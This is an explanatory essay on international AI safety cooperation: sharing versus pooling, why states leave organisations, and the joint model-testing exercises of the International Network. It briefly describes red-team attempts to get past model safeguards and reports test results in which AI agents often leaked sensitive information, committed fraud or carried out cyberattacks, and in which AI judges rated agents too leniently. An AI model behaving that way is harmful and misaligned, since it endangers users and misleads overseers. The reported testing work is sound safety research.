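# Information Sharing and Pooled Resources in International AI Safety Cooperation

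## Two forms of cooperation and three tests of survival

Governments cooperate on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence by measuring what the newest systems can do, warning one another of dangers and paying for research on making the systems safer. Most of this work has taken place since November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and founded a government body to test AI models. Governments can cooperate by sharing what they know, or by pooling money and equipment in something they run together.

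The two forms of cooperation require different budget commitments from a science minister. In a joint testing exercise, experts from several countries run the same tests on AI models and compare results. Taking part occupies a few specialists for a few months, and the ministry can skip the next round. Helping to found a shared research facility means helping to pay for a building and staff every year for a decade, and most of those bills will fall to the minister's successors.

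The joint exercises held so far have required modest contributions. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), the AI Office supplied technical expertise and was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. But governments can usually leave an arrangement easily if joining it took little commitment, and few may agree to build a facility that nobody can easily leave.

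### Sharing and pooling

Information sharing is cooperation in which each party keeps its own money, staff and equipment and passes on findings, methods, warnings or access. In 2024 the British and American testing bodies agreed to exchange information and experts and to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists what such bodies might want to send each other: notice of the date a company plans to start training a model, collections of dangerous answers from models, and data on a model's inner workings. They would need secure channels to send any of this. Companies also have a reason to favor information sharing, since without it they answer the same questions for one government after another.

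Pooled resources are money, equipment or staff under shared control, so no party can direct them alone. Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety research needs a very large amount of computing. States might therefore have to build and maintain computers jointly, as they already do with the equipment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Bucknall and colleagues expect economies of scale and more trust in the results, because every partner helps build and maintain the machine that produces them. They also warn that if the shared machine builds on national systems, a government may have to show a rival how those systems work.

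Information sharing and pooling differ in who controls the resource. If Britain gives Canadian researchers free time on a British supercomputer, that counts as information sharing, however large the gift, because British officials can end the access next week. If both countries pay for a machine and a joint board allots the hours, they have pooled it. The same distinction applies to people. A scientist on loan who still answers to a ministry at home is part of an exchange, while one whom a joint laboratory hires and directs is a pooled resource.

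### Why "hard" and "soft" are not enough

Writers on international agreements usually sort them into "hard" and "soft" law. The most influential definition of the two comes from Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), and Shaffer and Pollack adopt it in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). Hard law consists of precise, legally binding obligations that a third party has authority to interpret and implement. Law is soft if any of these properties is weaker. In a companion article, *The Concept of Legalization* (2000), Abbott, Keohane and colleagues treat obligation, precision and delegation to a third party as three scales that vary independently. They add that an explicitly non-binding declaration can have exactly the same content as a treaty.

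None of these scales measures who controls the money. Delegation is the closest, but it covers authority to make and apply rules, which a court can have without controlling any shared resources. Abbott and colleagues rate the arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union high on obligation and precision, although each side kept its own budget, staff and missiles. The World Bank, which they rate low on both, holds capital from its member governments that none of them can direct alone.

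Whether leaving a cooperative arrangement would break the law is a separate question from whether one party can take its resources back, and all four combinations of answers exist. People conflate the two questions when, in everyday speech, they call a joint laboratory "hard" and an exchange of reports "soft".

| | Information sharing | Pooled resources |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | International Health Regulations: states must notify the World Health Organization of certain outbreaks | CERN: member states owe yearly payments under a convention |
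| **Non-binding** | Joint tests of AI models by national testing bodies | Green Climate Fund: governments pledge whatever sums they choose |

The climate fund does not fit its cell perfectly. A pledge alone creates no legal duty, but a government may later sign a contribution agreement that does, and a board controls the money once it arrives.

Legal force still matters, and Shaffer and Pollack collect the arguments for and against binding agreements. A government that breaks a binding promise risks sanctions and damage to its reputation, and if a treaty has become domestic law, people at home can use it to hold their government to its promise. But states bargain longer and harder over binding texts and find them difficult to change afterwards. Non-binding texts are quicker to agree, intrude less on sovereignty and leave room to learn. Room to learn is especially important in AI, where a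 test that was demanding last year may be trivial now.

Governments can lawfully leave many binding treaties. Abbott and colleagues note that most arms control agreements let a state withdraw if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Under many other treaties, a member need only give notice and wait. A treaty on AI safety would very probably have a similar withdrawal clause.

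### What it takes to test a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change as new ones appear. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) said that, in its early work, it selected systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. As a rough guide, it used the amount of compute (the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI) that went into training them. It acknowledged that this method could miss other risky systems.

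A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and nobody can yet tell from them everything the model can do, so testers have to run it and watch. The simplest method is to give the model a long list of questions and mark its answers. In an uplift study, researchers have some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it, then compare the two groups. The AI Safety Institute, in its early account of its methods, described the aim as estimating how much difference a model makes to what a malicious person could do. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and let it work through many steps largely on its own. Testers may also try to get past the model's safeguards and obtain help that the developer trained it to refuse.

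All this requires access, and the leading American companies keep their weights on their own servers, so an outsider can test a model before release only with the developer's permission. Testing at that stage is valuable because the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch. Access ranges from sending questions through an ordinary interface to handling the weights themselves, and deeper access creates more opportunities for theft or leaks. RUSI (2026), a London defence and security think tank, held workshops and developed a matrix to match each type of access with its risks.

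Testing also takes a lot of compute, because an agent may work on a single task for hours and testers must repeat the task many times to get a reliable figure. Standard tests cap the compute an agent may use. When the AI Security Institute raised those caps, its estimates of both capabilities and the speed of frontier progress changed. Two governments could therefore test the same model with different amounts of compute and honestly report different levels of danger. They would need to agree on a compute allowance to make their results comparable, and the poorer government might need to borrow or pool compute to run the test at all.

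Money does not remove every obstacle. The UK government argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding document, that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. If so, governments will be most reluctant to share the details of the tests they are best placed to run.

### Who holds what

The largest difference between AI and the older precedents is that private companies hold the models. Governments paid for the accelerators at CERN and control them through its council. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) stress in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Even in their home countries, the firms' commitments are largely voluntary. In December 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made voluntary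 pledges to the White House to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies' home governments can cut off foreign access to their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), it wanted to be sure that US systems were secure before partners received the models. The request was enough to interrupt access, without a statute or withdrawal from any agreement. The administration then reversed itself, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

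AI security institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, and their resources differ greatly. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public compute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Britain has the richer institute but depends for models to test on the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. Each country has something the other lacks, which ought to favour a deal, but Washington has the stronger bargaining position because CAISI can test American models without British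 help.

Middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea have real technical or economic weight but cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own. Lately they have been making agreements with each other. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) came out on 13 October, days after the dispute over British access ended. The two governments agreed to share information on frontier risks, but only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. All three are forms of information sharing.

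China is the other state with models near the frontier, and it is outside the Network, the ten-member group through which most of the institutes work together. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Foreign testers can examine such a model without permission, but they usually get access only when the public does, and nobody can recall it if they find something alarming.

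### Two stresses and three tests

Political turnover and rivalry strain cooperation among these actors. Turnover is a change in who governs, or in what the people in charge want, that leaves an arrangement with officials who did not create it. The obvious case is an election, and UK AISI, which began under a Conservative government, has continued under Labour. Turnover can also happen within one administration. CAISI's director was out within days of his appointment in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later.

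Rivalry is the fear that a partner, or someone the partner shares with, will gain an advantage from what one contributes. It is strongest between the United States and China. The September episode suggests that a milder form exists between close allies, though the White House gave security as its reason, and that may be true.

An arrangement can come through these strains in better or worse condition, and three tests separate the cases.

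An arrangement passes the existence test if it still has staff and a budget, even under a new name. This is the easiest test to apply but the least informative, since governments often find it less embarrassing to underfund an organisation than to close it.

The output test is whether the arrangement still produces what its founders set it up to produce. Shaffer and Pollack draw on the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means that behaviour conforms to a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. Members who promised very little can comply perfectly for decades. CAISI, although a national body, shows that an organisation can survive after some of its output stops. It still has staff and funds, and in October 2026 Reuters described it as playing a part in the government's testing of models before deployment. But it has stopped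 publishing its research, as ABC News reported in November. The White House may still be getting all the results it wants, while a foreign institute that relied on the published reports is getting nothing, so whether CAISI passes the test depends on which recipients one considers.

The membership test is whether the states most important to the arrangement's purpose are still taking part. For warnings about a new disease, the essential state is the one where the outbreak starts, however small or poor. For pre-release access to frontier models, it is currently the United States, and twenty other countries together could not make up for its absence. Formal membership is weak evidence of participation. The United States belongs to the Network, but the AI Security Institute did not name it among the participants in the 2025 joint exercise.

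Founders can also pass one test at the expense of another. They may keep a reluctant power in the group by asking less of every member, which protects membership but reduces output. Or they may go ahead with a smaller group that does more, and lose the state whose companies hold the models.

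## Why governments stay in or leave international arrangements

A government deciding whether to leave an arrangement has to compare its position as a member with the one it would have outside. Members receive benefits and pay a contribution. A government that leaves saves the contribution and may still receive some of the benefits, but leaving can bring losses of its own. On the simplest account, it stays if

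B − C > R − E

where B stands for the benefits of membership, C for the contribution, R for what the government would still receive after leaving, and E for the exit cost. The exit cost consists of losses that come on top of any benefits that stop. A departing member may give up its claim on shared equipment, owe dues for a notice period, lose contracts for its companies or get a name as an unreliable partner.

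Rearranging the terms gives (B − R) + E > C, where the left side is the benefits that only members receive plus the exit cost. A benefit, however large, gives a government no reason to stay if outsiders receive it too. A government that receives such benefits without contributing is free-riding.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They describe, in millions of pounds over five years, one government's membership of three arrangements: a safety report that anyone can download, a research fund financed by voluntary contributions, and a laboratory that the members have already built together.

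| | Benefits (B) | Contribution (C) | Still received after leaving (R) | Exit cost (E) | Value of staying (B − C) | Value of leaving (R − E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Published report** | 10 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| **Voluntary fund** | 40 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| **Shared laboratory** | 60 | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 | −20 |

A government that left could still read the report, but it would have no say over what the experts examine. Other donors would keep the fund going, and the research would still be available to everyone. Only members can run experiments at the laboratory, so a former member could only use the published papers. Its companies would also lose their contracts, a large part of what it would lose by leaving.

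On these figures the government stays in all three. Then an election brings in ministers who think the benefits of being inside or outside are worth half as much, while contributions and exit costs remain the same. For the report, staying is now worth 4 and leaving 3.5, so the government narrowly stays. For the fund, staying is worth 0 and leaving 8, so it leaves. For the laboratory, staying is worth −10 and leaving −25, so it stays because leaving would be worse, even though the new ministers think membership is a net loss.

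This protection exists only once the members have built a good part of the laboratory. Suppose the election comes before construction, when companies have few contracts to lose and the exit cost is 5 instead of 30. Leaving is then worth 0 and staying is worth −10, so the government leaves. In either case, money it has already spent and cannot recover should not affect the decision, though ministers may find it hard to write off.

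A government may also worry about relative gains, meaning that cooperation may help a rival more than itself. It will then count the rival's gains as a loss, but this is a reason to leave only if leaving would reduce those gains. A government that pulls its scientists out of a joint laboratory might hurt the rival considerably, but if it withdraws from a published report, the rival can still read it.

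Governments seldom do such a calculation, and they have options besides staying or leaving. They can pay late, send junior staff to meetings or threaten to leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) treats withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move by governments that have failed to get changes as members. It reports that, by some calculations, about 90% of threats to withdraw do not lead to withdrawal. The first Trump administration threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union in 2018, then negotiated lower costs for the United States and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. Such a threat is less believable when leaving would do the government serious harm, so a government that wants bargaining power may prefer arrangements it can leave with little harm.

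### The chance of leaving and the damage done

The condition above predicts whether a member will leave, but not how much the others lose if it does. An arrangement that is less likely to lose a member can still be harmed more by its departure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a large member has a 20% chance of leaving the report within ten years and a 5% chance of leaving the laboratory. Its departure would reduce the report's output by 5% and the laboratory's by 60%. The report is four times as likely to lose the member, but its expected loss is 1% of output (0.20 × 0.05), compared with 3% for the laboratory (0.05 × 0.60).

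When only one country can supply a component, the valuable contracts its companies could lose discourage it from leaving. But if it does leave, the other members have no replacement.

An information-sharing arrangement can be both likely to lose a member and badly damaged by the loss. Joint tests of AI models face this risk because they rely on the United States. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries producing aluminium ore, relied similarly on Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's supply. Australia announced in 1991 that it would leave, and the association later dissolved.

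*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) provides the best evidence on how withdrawals damage organisations. It follows 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died, and estimates how a withdrawal changed an organisation's risk of dying in the following year. Neither an average withdrawal nor the number of members leaving made a detectable difference, but the estimates imply that the risk was roughly five times as high after a founding member left.

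Some founders, however, may have left because the organisation was already failing. The United States and Brazil, both founders of the International Tin Council, declined to sign its renewed treaty in 1982, when new technology had cut demand for tin and the council was struggling to keep the price up. The council ended in 1990, and it might well have ended even if they had stayed.

Oddly, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that organisations were less likely to die after an economically powerful state left. This estimate calls for caution because it implies a risk of practically zero, which is what such a model produces when no organisation in the group happens to die in the year after the exit. The underlying cases are more informative. Of the 51 organisations that a powerful member left, 44 survived and five died. The United States withdrew from 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011,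 none of which died, and it later rejoined six.

These figures measure only whether an organisation still exists. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of the reforms. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more states, including France, had left by 2017. UNIDO still exists, but with less money and without several of its richest members.

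### What the historical record shows

Governments rarely withdraw from international organisations. According to Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization*, there were 387 withdrawals from 90 organisations (17% of the total) between 1914 and 2022. That is three or four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen over the past 10 to 15 years. The figures come from a dataset that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025), in *Exit from International Organizations*, built largely from news reports. Between 40% and 50% of the departing states later rejoined, depending on the version of the data.

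States are most likely to leave when their policy preferences have moved away from the other members' or when their power is declining. A declining state expects to have less bargaining power later, so it has reason to press its demands now. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no consistent link between withdrawal and nationalist or populist government. Nationalists have led some exits, but far more nationalist governments have stayed. For an AI arrangement, this would mean that a change of government matters mainly when the new ministers want something different from the arrangement, whatever they say about international bodies in general. These findings are correlations across a century of very different organisations, and a government that stays in but stops paying does not count as a withdrawal.

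Governments seldom leave international organisations, but many of the organisations themselves cease to exist. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) traced 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 and found that 218 of them (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Governments formally dissolved 58, let 48 lapse through inactivity and replaced 61 with successors. Most of the rest merged with another body. About half of the 218 ended within 20 years of their founding, which fits the worked example, where the laboratory was easiest to leave at the start. The AI bodies that governments have set up since 2023 are all still in this high-risk period.

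Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model to estimate how each characteristic of an organisation raises or lowers its risk of death, holding the others constant. Technical and scientific organisations had a risk about 40% lower than economic ones, and the gap was wider when she counted organisations with a successor as survivors. On that measure, security organisations had the highest risk, about 80% above that of economic ones. Organisations with many members also lasted longer, although she cautions that this may be because success attracts members.

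Of the 47 international organisations that existed when the First World War broke out, 16 did not survive the war and the decade after it. These included two of the 19 technical bodies and both security organisations. Many of the long-term survivors dealt with matters that were useful to everyone without threatening anyone, such as telegraph standards, postal rates and units of measurement.

AI safety involves both technical work and national security. Agreeing on how to measure a model's error rate is technical work of the kind that lasts. Testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon bears on national security, where organisations have the worst record.

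The commissions that controlled shipping on the Danube and the Rhine both survived the war, and they pooled resources in a way that few modern bodies do. Both had their own vessels, and the Danube Commission also collected dues from ships and could borrow on private markets. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni thinks their authority and expertise helped them survive. But the victors expelled Russia, Austria, Germany and Turkey from the Danube Commission, so it counts as a survivor despite a drastic change in membership. The Danube Commission also had an income that did not depend on its members' annual budgets, and a joint AI laboratory probably would not.

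Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, asked whether an international organisation's design affects its chances of survival. They sampled 150 organisations, balanced by region and field, and added a few prominent ones. By 2014, 36 had died, 16 had been replaced and nine had merged into another body. The clearest predictor of death was the size of the secretariat, an organisation's permanent staff. Organisations with more than 50 staff had a risk of death around 90% lower than smaller ones. Only four large organisations in the sample died, including the League of Nations.

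Debre and Dijkstra found that withdrawal provisions, amendment provisions and loosely worded mandates had no detectable effect on survival, even though diplomats negotiate such flexibility to help agreements survive shocks. Majority voting was a partial exception, as it was associated with a higher risk of ending in the early years and a lower risk later.

The staff result has two weaknesses. First, Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that powerful states may invest in the organisations they mean to keep, in which case a large staff is a sign of commitment rather than the cause of survival. Second, exact staff numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps were among those that had failed. If Debre and Dijkstra found no sign of a large secretariat in the literature, they recorded the organisation as small. An obscure body that collapsed early would usually be recorded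 this way, which could exaggerate the effect of staff size.

Other work supports the general pattern. *The Death of Major International Organizations* counts only 21 deaths among the most important bodies since 1815, a much lower rate than among minor ones. *What Kills International Organizations?* combines statistics with historical case studies and gives great weight to outside shocks. Debre and Dijkstra found no separate effect of wars between members, and they argue that big shocks mostly kill organisations with few staff.

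Many international organisations continue to exist without achieving much. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray 2018) studied 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. Gray counted an organisation as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much with each other as their size and distance would predict. She called it a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than that. About 52% of her sample was alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead. If zombies and dead organisations both count as failures, checking only whether an organisation still exists would miss nearly four in five failures.

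Gray attributes much of the difference to staff. Organisations whose officials could act independently did better, as did those with headquarters in cities where skilled people want to live. She measured each city's appeal by the hardship allowance the US State Department pays its employees there. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown when Guyana was relatively prosperous, and it had trouble recruiting senior staff after conditions there deteriorated. AI institutes have a similar difficulty, since the people they need can earn far more at the companies whose models the institutes test. But trade is a crude measure of an organisation's output, because it responds to many things that no secretariat controls.

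None of this research separates sharing information from pooling resources. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni left out budgets because comparing nineteenth-century sums with modern ones would mean little, and her technical category could include both a standards bureau and a particle accelerator. Staff size comes closest to measuring pooling, since an organisation's own officials are a pooled resource. But a large secretariat may only compile statistics, and a lasting information exchange can run with very few people. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their controls on arms exports, has 13 staff.

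The studies also cover only formal organisations with at least three member states and a permanent secretariat or headquarters. This excludes two-country agreements, such as the one between Britain and Canada, and informal groups of testing bodies. Most cooperation on AI safety therefore falls outside the studies, and their findings apply to it only by analogy.

### Do arrangements last because they ask little?

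Survival may be a poor sign of success, even where an organisation keeps its members and all of them obey its rules. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states mostly sign agreements that require little they would not have done anyway. They therefore disagreed with scholars who had concluded from states' high rate of compliance that enforcement matters little. They defined an agreement's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Governments have more to gain by cheating on a deep agreement, so stronger punishments are needed to deter them. High compliance with shallow agreements therefore does not show that states would comply with deep ones.

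The membership condition gives the same result. If the contribution is close to zero, a government will stay for almost any benefit, so its continued membership is mainly evidence that membership requires little. Joint tests of AI models could continue for decades on those terms. The "zombie" organisations in Gray's sample suggest that many international organisations survive this way.

The objection is weaker for coordination problems, in which everyone wants a common standard and nobody gains by departing from it. Gray notes that such problems may need hardly any organisation. A postal union requires little of its members and is still extremely useful. Common methods for testing AI models could work the same way, because a laboratory gains nothing by using an incompatible method of its own. Sharing warnings about dangerous models is harder. A government may have good reason to keep quiet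 about a weakness in its own companies' products, and an agreement that made it disclose the weakness would be deep in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's sense.

Defenders of modest beginnings reply that shallow agreements can deepen. The standard example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of trade rules that was succeeded in 1995 by the World Trade Organization, which has more members and stronger institutions. In Debre and Dijkstra's sample, GATT was one of only two organisations that began with a small secretariat and grew far beyond 50 staff. Among Gray's cases, the Andean Community of South American states strengthened its central institutions in 1993. One plausible explanation is that leaving becomes harder as governments and companies adapt their practices to an arrangement, so members can ask more of one another without driving anyone out.

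These successes are easy to identify in hindsight, and none of the studies counts how many shallow agreements stayed shallow. In the same sample as the Andean Community, more than a third of the organisations were zombies. But one of Gray's three main models links more ambitious plans for integration with a higher risk of death, so an ambitious start is no safer. A shallow AI arrangement therefore deserves credit for deepening only once its members begin to commit more. Gray has since proposed checking this by comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record.

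### The American withdrawals of January 2026

The United States is now providing a large test of these ideas. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every intergovernmental organisation to which the country belonged. On 7 January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the United Nations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call the length of the list unprecedented, but point out that it included only a handful of the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations to which the United States belongs. Most of the other non-UN bodies on the list were forums, coalitions, funds and programmes.

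The table groups some of the bodies by their main work, because nearly all also have a small secretariat that members pay for jointly.

| Body | Main work | Mainly shares or pools | US decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Lead and Zinc Study Group | Market statistics | Shares | Leave |
| International Tropical Timber Organization | Trade data and policy advice, some project grants | Shares | Leave |
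| Conservation centre for cultural property (ICCROM) | Training and expert advice | Shares | Leave |
| Colombo Plan Council | Training and technical help in Asia and the Pacific | Shares | Leave |
| Four UN regional commissions | Economic research and statistics | Shares | Leave |
| UN University | Research by its own staff | Pools | Leave, though it has no member states |
| World Bank | Lending from members' capital | Pools | Stay |
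| United Nations as a whole | Political forum, peacekeeping, shared budget | Both | Stay |

The list also includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports Americans can still read for free. The membership condition predicts that a government that places little value on the panel's work will leave in such a case. The list did not include ITER, the international fusion project.

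The United States' degree of control over an organisation explains its withdrawals better than whether the organisation pooled resources or shared information. The withdrawal list contained funds as well as forums, and the United States separately left the Green Climate Fund and the World Health Organization. It remains in the World Bank, where it has the largest vote, hosts the headquarters and plays an outsized part in choosing the president. Leaving the United Nations would mean giving up its veto in the Security Council. The bodies on the list were mostly small ones in which the United States had less influence, and many worked on development, the environment or gender, which the administration did not want to support. If control is the reason, pooling keeps a powerful state in an arrangement when that state has a large share of the control, which other members may not like.

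Some of the withdrawals may never happen, because most organisations impose a waiting period of six months to a year, during which a government can change its mind. Others may be reversed. The United States is due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, on 31 December 2026, for the third time. It left under Ronald Reagan and came back in 2003, when George W. Bush was looking for international support over Iraq. It left again in 2018 and returned under Joe Biden in 2023, partly because his administration did not want China to set global standards while the United States was absent.

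## Shared evaluations of AI models

Five weeks after President Trump ordered the withdrawals of January 2026, the US government confirmed that it was staying in the Network. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, announced this in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) and added that CAISI would use its membership to advocate for US interests.

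The Network dates from November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. So far, they have mostly shared knowledge of how to test models.

### How a joint test works

The July 2025 exercise, a study of AI agents, is the best one to follow step by step because UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes who did what. Every member except the United States took part.

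The participants first chose to focus on the risks of agents leaking sensitive information, committing fraud or carrying out cyberattacks. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

The dataset for leaks and fraud had about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools for the agents, some contributed by France and Kenya. Six countries translated the material into their own languages. Translating tests is harder for agents than for chatbots, because an agent also reads the names of its tools, and someone has to decide whether to translate those too. For cybersecurity, the participants used Cybench and Intercode, two public collections of hacking problems.

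The participants also had to agree on what counted as a pass. An agent may attempt something harmful but fail because a tool breaks, and a grader who looks only at the outcome would call that safe. The grading therefore covered each agent's steps as well as its final result. Two other AI models acted as judges, and people in the participating countries checked those judgments in their own languages.

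The models were easy to obtain. The cybersecurity group used two open-source models, which anyone can download, and the group working on leaks and fraud tested one open-weight and one closed model. UK AISI published the results with letters in place of the models' names because the participants wanted to improve their methods, not rank products.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office then ran the hacking problems. They started from the same settings so that differences between countries would not just reflect differences in set-up. An agent had ten attempts at each problem and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. The temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7. Each institute then changed different settings to see the effects.

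Results from different countries can differ by chance alone. If a model has an even chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it could easily succeed three times out of ten in one country and seven times out of ten in another. To compare the results, the participants used a statistical method called HiBayES, which accounts for how the attempts are grouped and gives a range of uncertainty for each estimate. Staff from five members also read the records of what the agents had done.

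Those records showed that the agents had run into bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The scores alone would not have shown this. The tasks were still solvable, but the bugs may have made the models look less capable than they were.

### What the three exercises found

In the first exercise, a trial run in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The US Commerce Department announced the results when it launched the Network in San Francisco.

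The second exercise tested whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders and six other members as participants. The United States is not on the list either. Australia drew its experts from the national science agency, a university institute and three smaller organisations, so a country could evidently contribute without a large testing body of its own.

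| Exercise | Led by | Models | Languages | Tasks | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **November 2024** | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Several | Academic knowledge, accuracy about a supplied text, language skills | Small changes in method can alter results a great deal |
| **February 2025** | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Ten | Harmful requests in conversation | The strength of safeguards varies with language and type of harm |
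| **July 2025, leaks and fraud** | Singapore | Two agents and two judges, all unnamed | Nine | About 1,500 agent tasks | Agents often behave unsafely, and AI judges are too lenient |
| **July 2025, cybersecurity** | Britain | Two unnamed open-source models | Not studied | Two public sets of hacking problems | The best settings differ from model to model |

In the July 2025 results on leaks and fraud, agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tests. They did slightly better in English than in the other languages overall, but not for every model or risk. Even the best combinations of model and risk reached only 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational tests. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model's safeguards work less well when it can act as well as talk.

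The AI judges disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time in one case and 28% in the other. In most languages they were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies, so a government that relied on automated grading would have thought the agents safer than they were. The smaller members contributed most to the human grading, since an institute in London can buy more compute but may struggle to find people who can judge an agent's conduct in Kiswahili or Korean.

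The cybersecurity findings were mostly about how to run the tests. One model became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. The participants warned that stronger models might behave differently, and UK AISI has found elsewhere that raising token limits does change its estimates for frontier systems.

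The shared evaluations survived a change of government in Washington. Six months into the new administration, the other members ran what UK AISI then called the Network's largest exercise. They could do so because it required nothing that only the United States could supply. The exercises are easy to free-ride on, since the United States could read the published results without lending any staff.

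### A new name and a narrower task

In December 2025, CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. By then the Network had dropped "safety" from its name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published two months later, describes the group as having "re-focused its work" on the science of evaluation.

The members agreed on eight points. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check the records for faults. They should report each evaluation separately, state their uncertainty, and explain the main findings in terms a policymaker can follow. They should match the test conditions to the question, because a model's best possible performance differs from its everyday performance. They should also consider how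 models behave in different languages and cultures.

Few competent testers would object to this list. But the members had not settled whether a test should rest on a theory of how a capability could lead to harm, or how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. They also had not settled how much evaluators should disclose, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability may help someone reproduce it.

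UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that some members later proposed. Canada's institute recommended publishing a test's purpose and method but withholding sensitive material, such as data on chemical and biological weapons or ways around a model's safeguards. That is sensible for publication, but it does not settle what members should share with one another privately. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start with quick tests and investigate further only where those tests find something.

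The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first detailed guidance in July 2026, when its members met in Seoul. *Best Practice* is a manual for outside evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. Under this guidance, evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions, and then check that the test measures it. They should also avoid tests on which all the best models already score highly, and watch for models that were trained on the questions.

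To keep results comparable, the manual advises evaluators to always score answers by the same criteria, but it does not require them to give every model the same instructions. When the aim is to find out what a model can do, an instruction that suits one model may make another seem less capable than it is. Two governments could then properly test two models with different prompts, provided they graded the answers the same way.

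The manual does not cover tests of agents, attempts to break through safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also gives no guidance on interpreting results. These areas matter most for severe risks. The Network explains that new evaluators will probably start with automated tests, and it plans to work on agents next. The subject it chose was also uncontroversial, and the manual builds on a guide that NIST had already drafted.

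The Network still exists and has kept all ten members, at least on paper. The United States is active in its discussions of method, although it is missing from the published lists of participants in both 2025 exercises. The Network may have had to narrow its purpose to survive and keep its members. NIST says that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the early consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work. No public evidence shows that the other members changed the Network's name to keep the United States in, but the change suited an administration that had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute.

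### Testing a model before its release

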